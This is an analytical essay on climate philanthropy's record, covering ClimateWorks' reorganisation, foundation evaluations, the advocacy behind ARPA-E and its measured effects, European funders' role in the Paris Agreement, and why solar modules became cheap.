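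Closing coal plants two years earlier can still avoid a lot of emissions. A 500-megawatt coal plant running 60% of the time emits roughly 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and replacing it with gas avoids more than half of that. If the campaign brought forward just 50 such closures by two years, it avoided about 150 million tonnes. Bloomberg Philanthropies' $170 million works out to a little over $1 a tonne, although other donors also contributed and utilities had to pay for the replacement power.

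### ClimateWorks after the "billion-dollar bet"

Hewlett and Packard commissioned a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks' first years from Gayle Peterson, co-founder of the consultancy pfc Social Impact Advisors. Peterson later called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". Her study found that ClimateWorks had no clear structure, failed to attract other funders, and was not collaborative enough or open enough to feedback. It also found that ClimateWorks' technical approach did not account for changing attitudes and events beyond its control.

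The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the study described the effort as both "brilliant" and "an epic failure". Few outsiders could read the study until WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member. In early 2018, it was still not on ClimateWorks' website.

"Went bust" is too harsh a judgement on the grants as a whole, since ClimateWorks also paid for work on car standards and many other policies that didn't depend on the Senate. The organisational failures are more damaging in one respect, because ClimateWorks could have listened to its grantees, whereas it had no control over Republican primaries.

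Charlotte Pera became chief executive of ClimateWorks in 2012. That November about 20 people from the three founding foundations met at Hewlett to decide what to do next, and the meeting grew into the Funders Table, an informal group that had members from about 20 institutions by 2020. ClimateWorks built a database of who was funding what, organised meetings on subjects such as cooling and clean transport, and looked for international work that no one else was paying for. Larry Kramer, then Hewlett's president, said that the new version of ClimateWorks "was really designed to address what we learned didn't work". Pera wanted funders to learn and plan together without having to share exactly the same vision.

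Foundations gave $1.6–1.8 billion to climate mitigation in 2019, about eight times what the founders were giving in 2008. Nobody can say how much of that growth came from ClimateWorks and how much from rising alarm about the climate. ClimateWorks was spending $76–94 million a year, about 5% of the 2019 total, so it no longer had the money to direct the field.

Edouard Morena, who studies climate philanthropy, thought in 2020 that it was still "a very closed kind of network", in which groups outside the shared strategy struggled to get money. Kramer partly agreed, saying that ClimateWorks had kept funding its old affiliates because it wrongly thought they would otherwise stop sharing information, and that it was winding those grants down. ClimateWorks has also had an outside organisation survey its grantees anonymously, most recently in 2024, according to ClimateWorks Foundation's *Listening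 to lead* (2025). These reforms address the complaint about feedback, but funders who meet regularly could still come to share the same mistaken assumption, as they did about a carbon price.

Many funders now agreed that they had neglected politics. Justin Guay, a programme officer at Packard, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that funders had been "too technocratic, too top down" and politically naive. But they disagreed about the remedy. The investor Tom Steyer concluded that climate was a political fight and put more of his money into building a progressive majority. Hewlett's environment director, Jonathan Pershing, wanted to work with the centre and the right, and Hewlett funded free-market think tanks that supported a tax on greenhouse gases. These strategies can undermine each other, since protests that mobilise the left may make it harder for Republicans to cooperate.

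### What Hewlett and MacArthur evaluated

In 2017, the Hewlett Foundation reviewed its previous five years of climate grants. It hired two policy and evaluation experts, David Gardiner and Jim Wolf, to assess whether philanthropy was on the right path to support the deep emissions cuts needed to keep warming below 2°C. The foundation used their qualitative assessment to design its 2018–2023 strategy. A review like this can expose gaps in a plan, but it can't measure how much the grants reduced emissions.

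MacArthur hired two consultancies, Grassroots Solutions and M+R, to evaluate the climate programme it had begun in 2014. They set out how the foundation expected its grants to lead to change, chose starting points of 2012 for the United States and 2015 for India, and tracked many indicators through 2017, including emissions, new policies, renewable power and how often politicians talked about climate change. Their report, MacArthur Foundation's *Climate Solutions Big Bet* (2018), shows that American wind generation rose by 61% from 2012 to 2016 and output from large solar plants grew more than eightfold.

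The evaluators defined outcomes, including those gains, as the combined result of MacArthur's strategy and other people's efforts, and they had no comparison group to separate the two. The American starting point is also a problem, because MacArthur had funded climate policy work through the Energy Foundation since 1991.

The evaluators judged MacArthur's strategy leniently. In 2012 climate change made up only about half a percent of what American candidates and policymakers talked about, and the evaluators took this as support for the foundation's plan to connect climate change with health, security and the economy. By 2017 politicians were still saying little about climate change, and the evaluators found limited evidence that messages making these connections had spread. They nonetheless judged most of the strategy "sound and relevant", so it is hard to see what result on this measure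 would have counted against it.

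## Campaigning for public energy research and ARPA-E, 2005–2026

While the Senate was giving up on cap and trade, a new agency in the Department of Energy was already funding energy technology that private investors consider too uncertain. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a useful test of innovation advocacy because it has its own budget line and because researchers have compared the companies it funded with those it turned down.

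### From a competitiveness report to a budget

ARPA-E began as a proposal for keeping the American economy competitive. In 2005 members of Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to do that. The Academies' committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, reported that October. Its report, published in final form as *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2007), was mostly about schools and basic research. It recommended increasing federal spending on long-term basic research by 10% a year for seven years, which would almost double it. It also proposed an energy agency modelled on DARPA, the defence research agency whose projects led to the internet. The new agency's budget would start at $300 million a year and reach $1 billion within about six years.

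Some people doubted that DARPA's model would work for energy. *Should Congress Establish "ARPA-E," the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy?* (2006), the House Committee on Science's briefing for a March hearing, lists the objection that such an agency might not address the actual barriers to new energy technology. DARPA can often count on the armed forces to buy what it develops, but a new battery or generator has to compete with cheap, familiar equipment that does the same job.

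Congress created ARPA-E in the America COMPETES Act of August 2007 but gave it no money until 2009. Nearly all the first funding came from the Recovery Act, that year's stimulus law. ARPA-E (2009) reported a starting budget of $415 million and 3,700 short proposals in response to its first call. In October 2009, the agency announced awards for 37 projects.

Foundations had little visible part in establishing ARPA-E. A committee of scientists and executives proposed the agency, and Congress funded it in response to a recession. The closest foundation-backed effort was the National Commission on Energy Policy, a group of business, labour, academic and environmental figures that Hewlett and several other foundations set up in 2002. In December 2004 the commission proposed roughly doubling federal energy research and paying for it by selling emissions permits. That may have made bigger research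 budgets more respectable in both parties, but the proposal was for energy research in general, and ARPA-E's design came from the Augustine committee. The commission later became part of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that four former Senate leaders founded in 2007.

Philanthropic money is easier to find in the agency's later history, though the documented amounts are small. The National Academies paid for *Rising Above the Gathering Storm, Revisited* (2010), a follow-up by members of the original committee. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York funder of scientific research, and the Department of Energy shared the cost of the Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, the first big evaluation of the agency. The department paid for the second, published in August 2026.

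From 2010 the best-known campaigners were executives. Augustine, Bill Gates and the heads of several large companies formed the American Energy Innovation Council, which the Bipartisan Policy Center hosted. They asked for $16 billion a year for clean energy innovation, about three times what the government was then spending, and $1 billion a year for ARPA-E. In 2015 the council complained that the government spent less on energy research than Americans spent on potato and tortilla chips, according to Inside Climate News. Some of these executives ran companies that could profit from the research, but they could make the case to Republicans who had no interest in hearing from environmental groups.

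### How the agency picks and drops projects

Each ARPA-E programme starts with a programme director, hired for a term of up to three years. Directors look for what the staff call "white space", meaning technical problems that companies and other government offices are neglecting. A director then makes the case for a programme to the head of the agency, whose approval the U.S. Code requires for every new programme. If the head agrees, the director invites proposals, chooses among them and sets technical milestones for each team. Applicants have to show that they have already tried to raise private money, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

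The directors keep visiting the teams after the awards. If a project misses its milestones, they can change the plan or recommend ending it, which frees money for more promising work. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request for the agency, *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, puts the length of a typical programme at about three years. This supervision is fairly expensive. In 2026 ARPA-E had up to 63 staff and set aside $40 million of its $350 million budget for staff, contractors and other running costs.

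Many public research agencies rely heavily on the average score from outside reviewers, but ARPA-E's directors can use their own judgement. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that the directors tend to choose proposals that reviewers disagree about, especially if at least one reviewer is enthusiastic. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 has a lower average than one with three 4s, but it may be the better choice for an agency that can accept many failures.

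ARPA-E's directors also fund different technologies from the Department of Energy's older offices. In 2010, a fifth of American clean-technology start-ups were solar companies. That year ARPA-E funded one solar start-up and nine working on energy storage, while the department's renewable energy office funded eight solar start-ups, according to *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020).

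ARPA-E has adjusted this model over time. Every three years it runs an open competition for ideas that don't fit any programme, and since 2019 its SCALEUP scheme has given more money to earlier winners that need to prove their technology at a larger scale. In December 2026 it launched FASTER, which *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) describes as an attempt to make quicker funding decisions on exploratory research. Hiring has become more conservative, though. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the committee behind the 2026 evaluation found that ARPA-E now recruits more directors late in their careers or from national laboratories, and that a large majority have never worked at a start-up.

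### Did the awards make a difference?

The 2017 evaluation found clear signs of progress but concluded that ARPA-E was too young to have met its goals. About a quarter of the funded teams had raised further money, half had published research and 13% had obtained patents, according to MIT Technology Review. These counts don't show what the teams would have done without the awards.

Critics doubted that ARPA-E's awards added much. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that too many early grants went to companies that already had private backing for similar technology, according to The Independent's *Donald Trump’s plan to scrap key climate change research institute condemned*. Goldstein and colleagues later found that 56% of the start-ups ARPA-E funded in 2010 had already raised venture capital. The awards may still have paid for work that investors wouldn't, because an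 investor may back a company but refuse to fund its riskiest project. Investment firms had told government auditors that they generally don't fund projects relying on unproven technology.

In the most careful published comparison, Goldstein and colleagues followed the 25 start-ups that won awards in 2010 and compared them with other young clean-technology companies, 1,287 firms in all. One comparison group was rejected applicants that the agency had publicly "encouraged", which suggests they had nearly won. The statistical models adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

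| Outcome for funded start-ups | Compared with similar start-ups | Compared with rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | About twice as many | More |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | No clear difference | About 4 to 18 times as much |
| Acquired or listed on a stock exchange | No clear difference | More likely |
| Still in business in 2019, or acquired or listed | No clear difference | More likely |

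The venture capital figures in the last column are calculated from the study's coefficients. The lower figure comes from the full sample, and the higher one from a smaller set of closely matched companies.

The comparison group greatly affects the results. In the matched set, rejected applicants raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as ordinary clean-technology start-ups, so the winners look very good beside them. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky or expensive plans, and its awards rescued some of them. The directors may also have been good at spotting the stronger companies. Goldstein and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart because the agency doesn't give out awards at random.

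The comparison with similar start-ups is not conclusive either. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had defended the agency in *ARPA-E* (2017) by arguing that its companies raised more private capital than other clean energy start-ups. Goldstein and colleagues also found that 52% of winners raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of other start-ups, but the difference was within the margin of error once they adjusted for the companies' characteristics before the awards. With only 25 winners, the data are consistent with anything from 30% less venture capital than similar start-ups to five times as much.

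The patent result is stronger, and it suggests the critics of 2006 were partly right. ARPA-E seems good at finding or producing inventions, but a company with an invention still has to pay for a factory and find customers. Entrepreneurs call this gap the "valley of death", and Goldstein and colleagues concluded the agency had not fully closed it within 10 to 15 years of the companies' founding.

ARPA-E also appears to change what scientists work on. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists who won federal grants with those of similar scientists who did not. The winners' research moved closer to the subject of their grants, and the shift was largest for ARPA-E. This supports one argument for the agency, that its money draws new people into clean energy.

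By the time of the 2026 evaluation, ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 new companies. Those companies had raised another $15.2 billion from private investors, according to Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Companies that won awards later obtained more patents and more money than those the agency turned down. This comparison is the most favorable to ARPA-E if the rejected companies are as weak as the ones from 2010. One member of the evaluation committee advised an investment firm with stakes in clean energy companies, some of which ARPA-E had funded, and another managed laboratory staff working on ARPA-E awards. The National Academies (2026) disclosed both conflicts and judged them unavoidable.

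The results of ARPA-E funding can depend on later policy. Fervo, which drills deep wells for geothermal power, had ARPA-E support as early as 2019 and went public in 2026. Natron, which used its award to develop sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina in 2024 but couldn't find investors for it and closed in 2025. Grist links the failure to Trump's re-election, which made investors less keen on electric vehicles. The committee wanted ARPA-E to move away from ordinary renewables and electric cars towards harder problems such as fusion, seasonal storage and carbon-free steel and cement. It also asked Congress to triple SCALEUP's annual budget from about $40 million to $120 million, because companies at that stage have few other sources of money.

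### What campaigners asked for and what they got

ARPA-E has survived several attempts to close or shrink it, but its budget has never come near the $1 billion a year that Augustine's committee and the executives wanted. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed abolishing it, arguing that private companies were better placed to do the work. Congress kept the agency and raised its budget from about $300 million in 2017 to $460 million in fiscal year 2025.

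The Energy Act of 2020 was a bigger legislative success. Congress added nuclear waste and the resilience of energy infrastructure to the agency's goals, and authorised a budget rising from $435 million in 2021 to $761 million in 2025. But an authorisation only sets a limit. Each year's spending law decides the actual sum, and in 2025 the agency received about 60% of what the Act allowed.

The second Trump administration then asked Congress to cut ARPA-E's budget by 57%. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), whose supporters include research universities, urged Congress to provide $500 million for fiscal year 2026. The final law, which Trump signed in January 2026, gave ARPA-E $350 million, which was $150 million more than the administration had requested and $110 million less than the year before.

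The administration asked for about $200 million again for 2027. The table shows how the House Appropriations Committee responded in April 2026 to this and some other proposed cuts. The figures, in millions of dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

| Programme | 2026 budget | Request for 2027 | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 350 | 200 | 300 |
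| Critical minerals and energy innovation | 1,883 | 1,122 | 1,850 |
| Wind and solar research (part of the row above) | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | 800 |

The committee reversed most of the cuts but agreed to end research on wind and solar power. Research budgets may be popular with both parties, but that has not protected the technologies most closely associated with climate policy. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the previous year's law had also cut new funding from $50 million to zero for the office that helps pay for first commercial-scale plants. Many companies funded by ARPA-E stall at about that stage.

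A vote in Congress also doesn't guarantee that the money will go where Congress intended. Trump withheld some of ARPA-E's funds during his first term. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*, his administration departed in 2025 from Congress's detailed instructions for dividing the Department of Energy's budget, although agencies had always followed such instructions before.

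### How many research dollars an advocacy dollar buys

Donors don't publish what they spend on defending ARPA-E, so any estimate of leverage has to assume a cost. For scale, Founders Pledge's *Reducing climate damage* reports that the organization gave $2 million in 2025 to the EFI Foundation, an energy think tank, for research on staff shortages at the Department of Energy and how to reform the department. If donors also spent $2 million on protecting ARPA-E's 2026 budget, and the $150 million above the administration's request is counted as the gain, the leverage would be $75 per dollar spent.

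If the donors deserve 10% of the credit, they secured $15 million of research, or $7.50 for each dollar they gave. If they deserve 1%, they secured $1.5 million, or 75 cents per dollar, and would have done better to pay for the research themselves. They break even if they deserve about 1.3% of the credit.

The lower figure seems more realistic for ARPA-E. Universities and companies it funds already lobby for it, and members of both parties have defended it for years. Third Way, a centrist think tank, led dozens of organisations that together sent lawmakers nearly 1,000 spending requests for the 2027 budget, covering many energy programmes. With so many advocates already, one more grant is unlikely to change much. A donor might have more influence on a programme with few natural supporters, such as research on clean cement, though a campaign for it would also be less likely to succeed.

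The estimate treats every research dollar as equally useful for the climate, which is generous. The administration's 2027 request emphasises reliable power and American energy dominance, and the department has recently funded work on mining critical minerals as well as fusion and long-duration storage. But a successful campaign can also affect later budgets, since Congress usually starts from the previous year's figure. If the $150 million gain lasted three years, even 1% of the credit would be worth $2.25 per dollar.

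### Sloan's grants for energy research

The Sloan Foundation mostly funded research directly. Since 2014 it has run a programme for academic research on low-carbon energy in the United States, much of it in economics and other social sciences. Two of its staff, Evan Michelson and Isabella Gee, reviewed a decade of grantees' reports in "Lessons From a Decade of Philanthropy for Interdisciplinary Energy Research", published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2024. By then Sloan had given about $107 million through more than 300 grants.

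Grantees said that Sloan's support had helped them raise at least another $75.2 million, or about 70 cents for every dollar of its grants. Some would surely have found other funding anyway. If Sloan deserves a tenth of the credit for the later money, each dollar it granted bought $1.07 of research. If it deserves full credit, each dollar bought $1.70. This range is much narrower than the one for the ARPA-E campaign. A foundation that pays for research can be fairly sure that some research will be done, and it can choose the subject.

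Several of the results Sloan's staff highlight came from governments using research it funded. In 2021 Sloan funded a scholar at George Washington University to study rebates for electric cars. The study found that lower-income buyers strongly preferred a discount at purchase to a tax credit months later, and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let dealers offer such a discount. Sloan also paid the think tank Resources for the Future to update methods for estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage that each extra tonne of emissions does. Federal and state agencies have since used some of the results. Both projects were research rather than campaigns, and they were useful partly because officials had a decision to make and lacked good evidence.

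In 2013 Sloan also supported field research, led by the Environmental Defense Fund, on methane leaks from oil and gas sites in Texas. The measurement methods later contributed to a methane-tracking satellite, which launched in March 2024 and failed in June 2025.

Sloan's staff also describe a project that missed its target. Researchers at Western Washington University wanted to learn whether showing buyers the results of an energy audit changed the sale price of a house. Complicated disclosure rules delayed them, and few homeowners signed up. Two years after the project should have ended, they had data on only a fraction of the homes they wanted, so they switched to surveys, interviews and modelling. Sloan cites this as a reason to let grantees adapt, which is reasonable, although the project left its original question about house prices largely unanswered. The review relies on accounts from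 grantees, who have more reason to report that a law used their findings than that nobody read their study.

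## European climate funders and the Paris Agreement, 2008–2026

European donors had their own regrantor, the European Climate Foundation (ECF), which worked almost entirely on policy. A group of foundations set it up in The Hague in February 2008, the year ClimateWorks began, and it became ClimateWorks's regional partner. ECF has no endowment, and the Oak Foundation in Geneva was one of its most important early backers. *Environment Programme Evaluation* (Ferm, Daudon and colleagues, 2015), an outside assessment that Oak commissioned, concluded that ECF would arguably not exist without Oak's support.

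### From cost curves to coalitions

ECF started out much like ClimateWorks. Johannes Meier, then its chief executive, wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2015 that ECF had based its first priorities on a marginal abatement cost curve and an analysis of the political openings in Brussels, Berlin, Paris, London and Warsaw. ECF pushed for sector-specific rules, such as fuel efficiency standards and building codes. Its staff hoped that a higher carbon price would achieve much of the remaining emissions cuts. *Design to Win* had expressed the same hope.

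Meier wrote that change turned out to happen in "rather oblique and non-linear ways". ECF therefore began working with industry leaders, unions and consumer groups as well as think tanks and environmental groups. *‘Incantatory’ governance* (Aykut, Morena and Foyer, 2020) quotes a 2011 strategy paper in which ECF aimed to move "society as a whole", including conservatives.

Meier's main example of the new approach was Agora Energiewende, a German think tank that ECF supported with the Mercator Foundation. Agora brought opposing sides together and gave them technical staff who could settle disputes about the data, instead of campaigning for one rule. Ferm and colleagues praised this model and, in the same passage, Germany's feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable power. The donors can't take credit for those tariffs, because Germany passed its main feed-in law in 2000, eight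 years before ECF existed.

### What the funders bought before Paris

The failure at Copenhagen discouraged many foundations from working on the UN climate talks. Edouard Morena, who studies climate philanthropy, wrote in *Alliance* that the largest climate funders stayed because they thought national policies needed the momentum of an international agreement. In April 2013 these funders launched the International Policies and Politics Initiative (IPPI), through which foundations could plan together, pool money and coordinate their grants. *The Price of Climate Action* (Morena, 2016) names five founders: ECF, ClimateWorks, Oak, Mercator and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF). ECF and ClimateWorks were regrantors, so some of the money came from the American foundations that funded them.

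That summer IPPI hosted allies including Greenpeace, Oxfam, the online campaign network Avaaz, a business network and several think tanks at a lake near Berlin. They came to define success at the 2015 Paris conference as an agreement with a long-term goal, a way to review and raise national commitments regularly, and common rules for reporting progress.

Under this plan each government would write its own pledge, so much of the work had to happen in national capitals. In January 2015 the Hewlett Foundation gave ClimateWorks $2 million to build communications teams in China, India and Brazil and to set up a Climate Briefing Service, which would supply government bodies with analysis tailored to their country. CIFF paid for studies of how thirteen countries that together produced over 75% of the world's emissions could decarbonise by 2050. It also funded a political and communications hub and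 assessments of governments' pledges, according to Itad's *Evaluation of the Children’s Investment Fund Foundation’s (CIFF) Contribution* (2014).

Poorer countries needed more basic help, since a small delegation can't follow dozens of parallel negotiations. In *The long road to Paris*, the London think tank IIED describes advising the Least Developed Countries group for five years and working closely with three successive chairs. Government aid agencies have long been among IIED's main funders, so foundations can't claim sole credit for this work.

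The media work was deliberately inconspicuous. Aykut and colleagues describe "unbranded" groups, including the Global Strategic Communications Council, whose staff coordinated what businesses, experts and campaigners told the press around events such as G7 summits and new scientific reports. Oak also supported public campaigning through the Global Call for Climate Action and 350.org. The analysts could advise governments while campaigners pressured them from outside, and the media staff tried to convince each government that the others were serious.

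The plan depended heavily on what companies expected governments to do. Suppose a clean steel plant will earn a company €60 million if governments keep tightening their climate policies, and lose it €40 million if they don't. The plant is worth building only if the company thinks tightening is more than 40% likely. If an agreement raises that estimate from 30% to 50%, the expected result changes from a €10 million loss to a €10 million profit. Once enough companies invest, clean technology gets cheaper and governments find it easier to tighten their policies. Laurence Tubiana, France's lead negotiator, said after the conference that the agreement had to be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

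The diplomats were still relying on technology. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told *Rolling Stone* that national targets would generate investment even if countries missed them, but that "you have to hope that somebody comes up with clean-energy technology" able to compete with fossil fuels. At the start of the Paris conference, a group of governments promised to double their spending on clean energy research, a pledge known as Mission Innovation.

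### How much difference did the money make?

Delegates adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. That night, at a party in central Paris, members of the IPPI network sang Queen's "We Are the Champions", and Morena writes that "they had themselves in mind". His book, based on interviews and documents, is the fullest account of their work, though some of the people he approached declined to talk or asked him not to name them. Morena judges IPPI the most elaborate foundation effort in the history of the climate talks and "possibly" the most effective. In Alliance, he quotes ECF's own claim that climate philanthropy "helped to lay the basis for the outcome".

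The best evidence for this is that all three of the network's criteria appear in the agreement. Countries must submit a new pledge every five years, each more ambitious than the last, and a global "stocktake" checks their combined progress between rounds (IISD 2015). But governments had long been considering this kind of deal. Aykut and colleagues trace it to a Japanese proposal of July 1991, which combined voluntary pledges with international review because the United States objected to binding targets. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord already contained the 2°C limit and the promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries. Because powerful governments already favoured these terms, the network had a good chance of seeing them adopted whatever it spent.

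Oak's evaluation can't settle the question, because Ferm and colleagues finished it in September 2015, three months before the Paris conference. It covers 2009 to 2014, when Oak gave $101.9 million in climate grants. The evaluators interviewed 50 people, most of whom Oak had suggested, and reviewed more than 30 documents that Oak provided. They warned that without a counterfactual they could judge only whether Oak had plausibly contributed to a result. One of Oak's aims was an agreement among countries producing 70% of the world's emissions, and the evaluators found that none existed yet.

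They didn't always follow their own warning. They wrote that Oak's grants "directly enabled" the European Parliament to include electric transport in policy drafts, but blamed the failure of the American cap-and-trade campaign on external factors. A funder judged this way will get credit for successes and no blame for failures.

Donors' leverage figures need care because several donors can count the same money. In the evaluation, Oak calculated that $11.1 million it gave through other grantmakers in 2013 had leveraged $55.7 million from other sources, or about $5 for each dollar, with the largest effect at ECF. But if six foundations each put $10 million into a common fund, each can say it leveraged the other $50 million, and together they would claim $300 million of leverage from a $60 million fund.

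Governments probably influenced the outcome much more than foundations did. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' emissions targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two countries produced about two-fifths of the world's emissions, and disagreement over how much each should do had obstructed the talks since the 1990s. Foundations had funded energy policy research in both countries, which may have made the targets easier to set. But the two presidents had their own reasons to make a deal, and their officials negotiated it.

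Governments also did much of the same work that the donors funded. The US State Department's *Climate Change Communications Package* gave American embassies and consulates talking points on the negotiations to use with host governments and the media. The International Climate Initiative's *International Climate Policy Dialogue* lists a series of papers the German government funded on the agreement's legal form, finance and structure.

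French diplomacy is harder to separate from the foundations' work. France chaired the conference, and its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, guided the final text through, but Tubiana chaired ECF while she led the French negotiating team. She had also founded IDDRI, a Paris think tank that attended the meeting near Berlin and, in 2014 and 2015, published seven papers on the main disputes. IDDRI says these papers circulated widely among negotiators. Tubiana may have brought the network's ideas into the French government, or the network may have chosen ideas that she and other diplomats already held.

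Countries would probably have reached some agreement based on voluntary pledges in 2015 even without IPPI, but the network could more plausibly have influenced how ambitious it was. The agreement's commitment to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C came from years of pressure by vulnerable countries, and it gave campaigners a stricter standard for judging national plans. Better briefings could also have made some pledges a little stronger. At today's average carbon price of $21 a tonne, Hewlett's $2 million grant would pay for itself by cutting emissions by about 95,000 tonnes. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of what China, India and Brazil emit in a year, which is too little for any evaluation to detect. A stronger pledge also doesn't necessarily cut emissions, because a government can promise what it already expects to happen, or miss its target without penalty.

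The earlier failure at Copenhagen is a further reason for caution. Closely linked foundations had funded two big initiatives there, the Global Call for Climate Action and Project Catalyst, according to The Philanthropist's *Book Review* (2019). By 2015 the donors had a better strategy, but the American president and Chinese leadership were also much more favourable. Two conferences are too few to separate the effect of the strategy from that of the politics.

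### A deal the United States could accept

Morena's main criticism, which he makes in *The climate brokers* (2020), is that foundations have consistently tried to fit American positions into the international climate regime. In *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*, he said that ClimateWorks' international strategy always came down to "How do we get the U.S. on board?" Charlotte Pera, who ran ClimateWorks, replied, "I never think about that." She said ClimateWorks sought the strongest climate policies and wanted the United States fully committed to the Paris Agreement and leading the effort to carry it out.

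Pera responds to a charge about motives, but Morena is mostly arguing about effects. The American constitution requires 67 senators to approve a treaty, and supporters of cap and trade had failed to get 60 votes for a domestic law. Obama could join the Paris Agreement on his own authority partly because it didn't make emissions targets legally binding. So whatever their motives, donors who supported a design based on national pledges were supporting one that suited Washington.

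It is less clear that they gave up anything achievable. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty with binding targets, and China and India didn't want binding limits on their emissions either. The agreement leaves out fossil fuels and trade rules. Rather than singling out the United States, Aykut and colleagues, who include Morena, blame Saudi Arabia and other fossil fuel interests for keeping energy out of the talks, and a coalition of industrialised and emerging economies for keeping trade out. Governments did call for a transition away from fossil fuels in the first global stocktake, in 2023.

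Morena (2018), in *Do Philanthropists Actually Love the Planet?*, goes further and holds the funders responsible for promoting a voluntary, market-based approach that had "clearly not delivered the required results". Three years was too soon to judge an agreement built on five-year cycles. He is more convincing on the concentration of money. In 2012 six foundations made over 73% of all grants for climate mitigation, and Hewlett and Packard alone made 48%. In Europe, Morena writes, groups that wanted to work seriously on climate change had to go through ECF. A group that preferred a binding treaty, or thought the UN talks a waste of time, had few other places to apply, so the funders had little chance of finding out whether its alternative would have been worse.

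### The agreement and its funders in 2026

Donald Trump first announced an American withdrawal in June 2017. This didn't change any other country's obligations, but the danger was that companies and governments might now expect less action from everyone. Foundations tried to limit the damage. Michael Bloomberg helped lead a coalition of American states, cities and businesses that promised to meet the national target anyway, and his foundation funded a summit in Paris that December. The United States rejoined the agreement under Joe Biden in 2021. Trump began a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

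The Paris Agreement was designed to accommodate American politics, but the United States still left. A stricter treaty would probably not have secured lasting American participation either, because the Senate was unlikely to approve one and a president could have tried to withdraw from it.

The donors have kept funding climate diplomacy. Before the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, Hewlett funded ECF's International Climate Politics Hub to press for stronger national pledges, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *European Climate Foundation*. Excluding the hub, ECF's spending on diplomacy rose from €4.1 million in 2024 to €9.8 million in 2025. The table groups programme spending from the European Climate Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*.

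| ECF programme spending, 2025 | € million | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds and platforms that ECF hosts, mostly for international energy work | 84.7 | 36 |
| Energy, industry, transport, land and finance | 83.9 | 35 |
| National transitions and public engagement | 47.4 | 20 |
| International affairs, including diplomacy and trade | 20.7 | 9 |
| Total | 236.7 | 100 |

Sector policy, ECF's original focus, still receives more than a third of this money. The "national transitions" and "public engagement" programmes, which reflect the shift to coalitions that Meier described, now receive more than twice as much as international affairs.

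ECF had an income of €257.8 million in 2025 and made 1,211 grants to 775 organisations. At least 62% of the income came from eight American organisations, led by the Sequoia Climate Foundation and the Climate Imperative Foundation. Half of ECF's 14 supervisory board members work for foundations that fund it, including the chair, Kate Hampton, who runs CIFF. Jonathan Pershing of Hewlett, a vice-chair, was once the lead American climate negotiator. Tubiana was ECF's chief executive throughout 2025, and the board discussed who should succeed her that year. These ties support Morena's description of a small and closely connected group, though they don't prove that American interests set ECF's strategy.

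Donors had committed €295.7 million to ECF for 2026 and €54.2 million for 2027 when it published the report. Its managers expect income to level off, with some variation from year to year. They list geopolitics and the exchange rate among the main risks to fundraising. The exchange rate matters because ECF receives most of its money in dollars and makes its grants mainly in euros.

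## Why solar power became cheap, and the advisers who drew on it, 2018–2026

By the time of the Paris conference, solar power was already close to competing with fossil fuels. Solar panels cost about $29 per watt of capacity in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation. Both camps in climate philanthropy cite this fall as evidence for their approach. Supporters of research funding point to the laboratories that developed better cells, while supporters of demand pull point to the subsidies that gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories. From 2018, a few organisations that advise donors were recommending climate charities, partly because solar power had become so much cheaper.

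### What made a solar module cheaper

Researchers used to study solar costs mainly by comparing them with total production. Costs fell by about 20% each time the world's cumulative production doubled, but that pattern can't show what caused the fall. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, took the module apart instead. They wrote its cost as a formula, which in simplified form is

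cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of output without faults).

Factory costs, which cover labour, electricity and equipment, fall per module as factories grow. Kavlak and colleagues applied the formula to 1980, 2001 and 2012. In 1980 a typical factory made 1 megawatt of modules a year, and the modules turned 8% of sunlight into electricity. By 2012 a typical factory made 1,000 megawatts a year, and the modules were 15.2% efficient.

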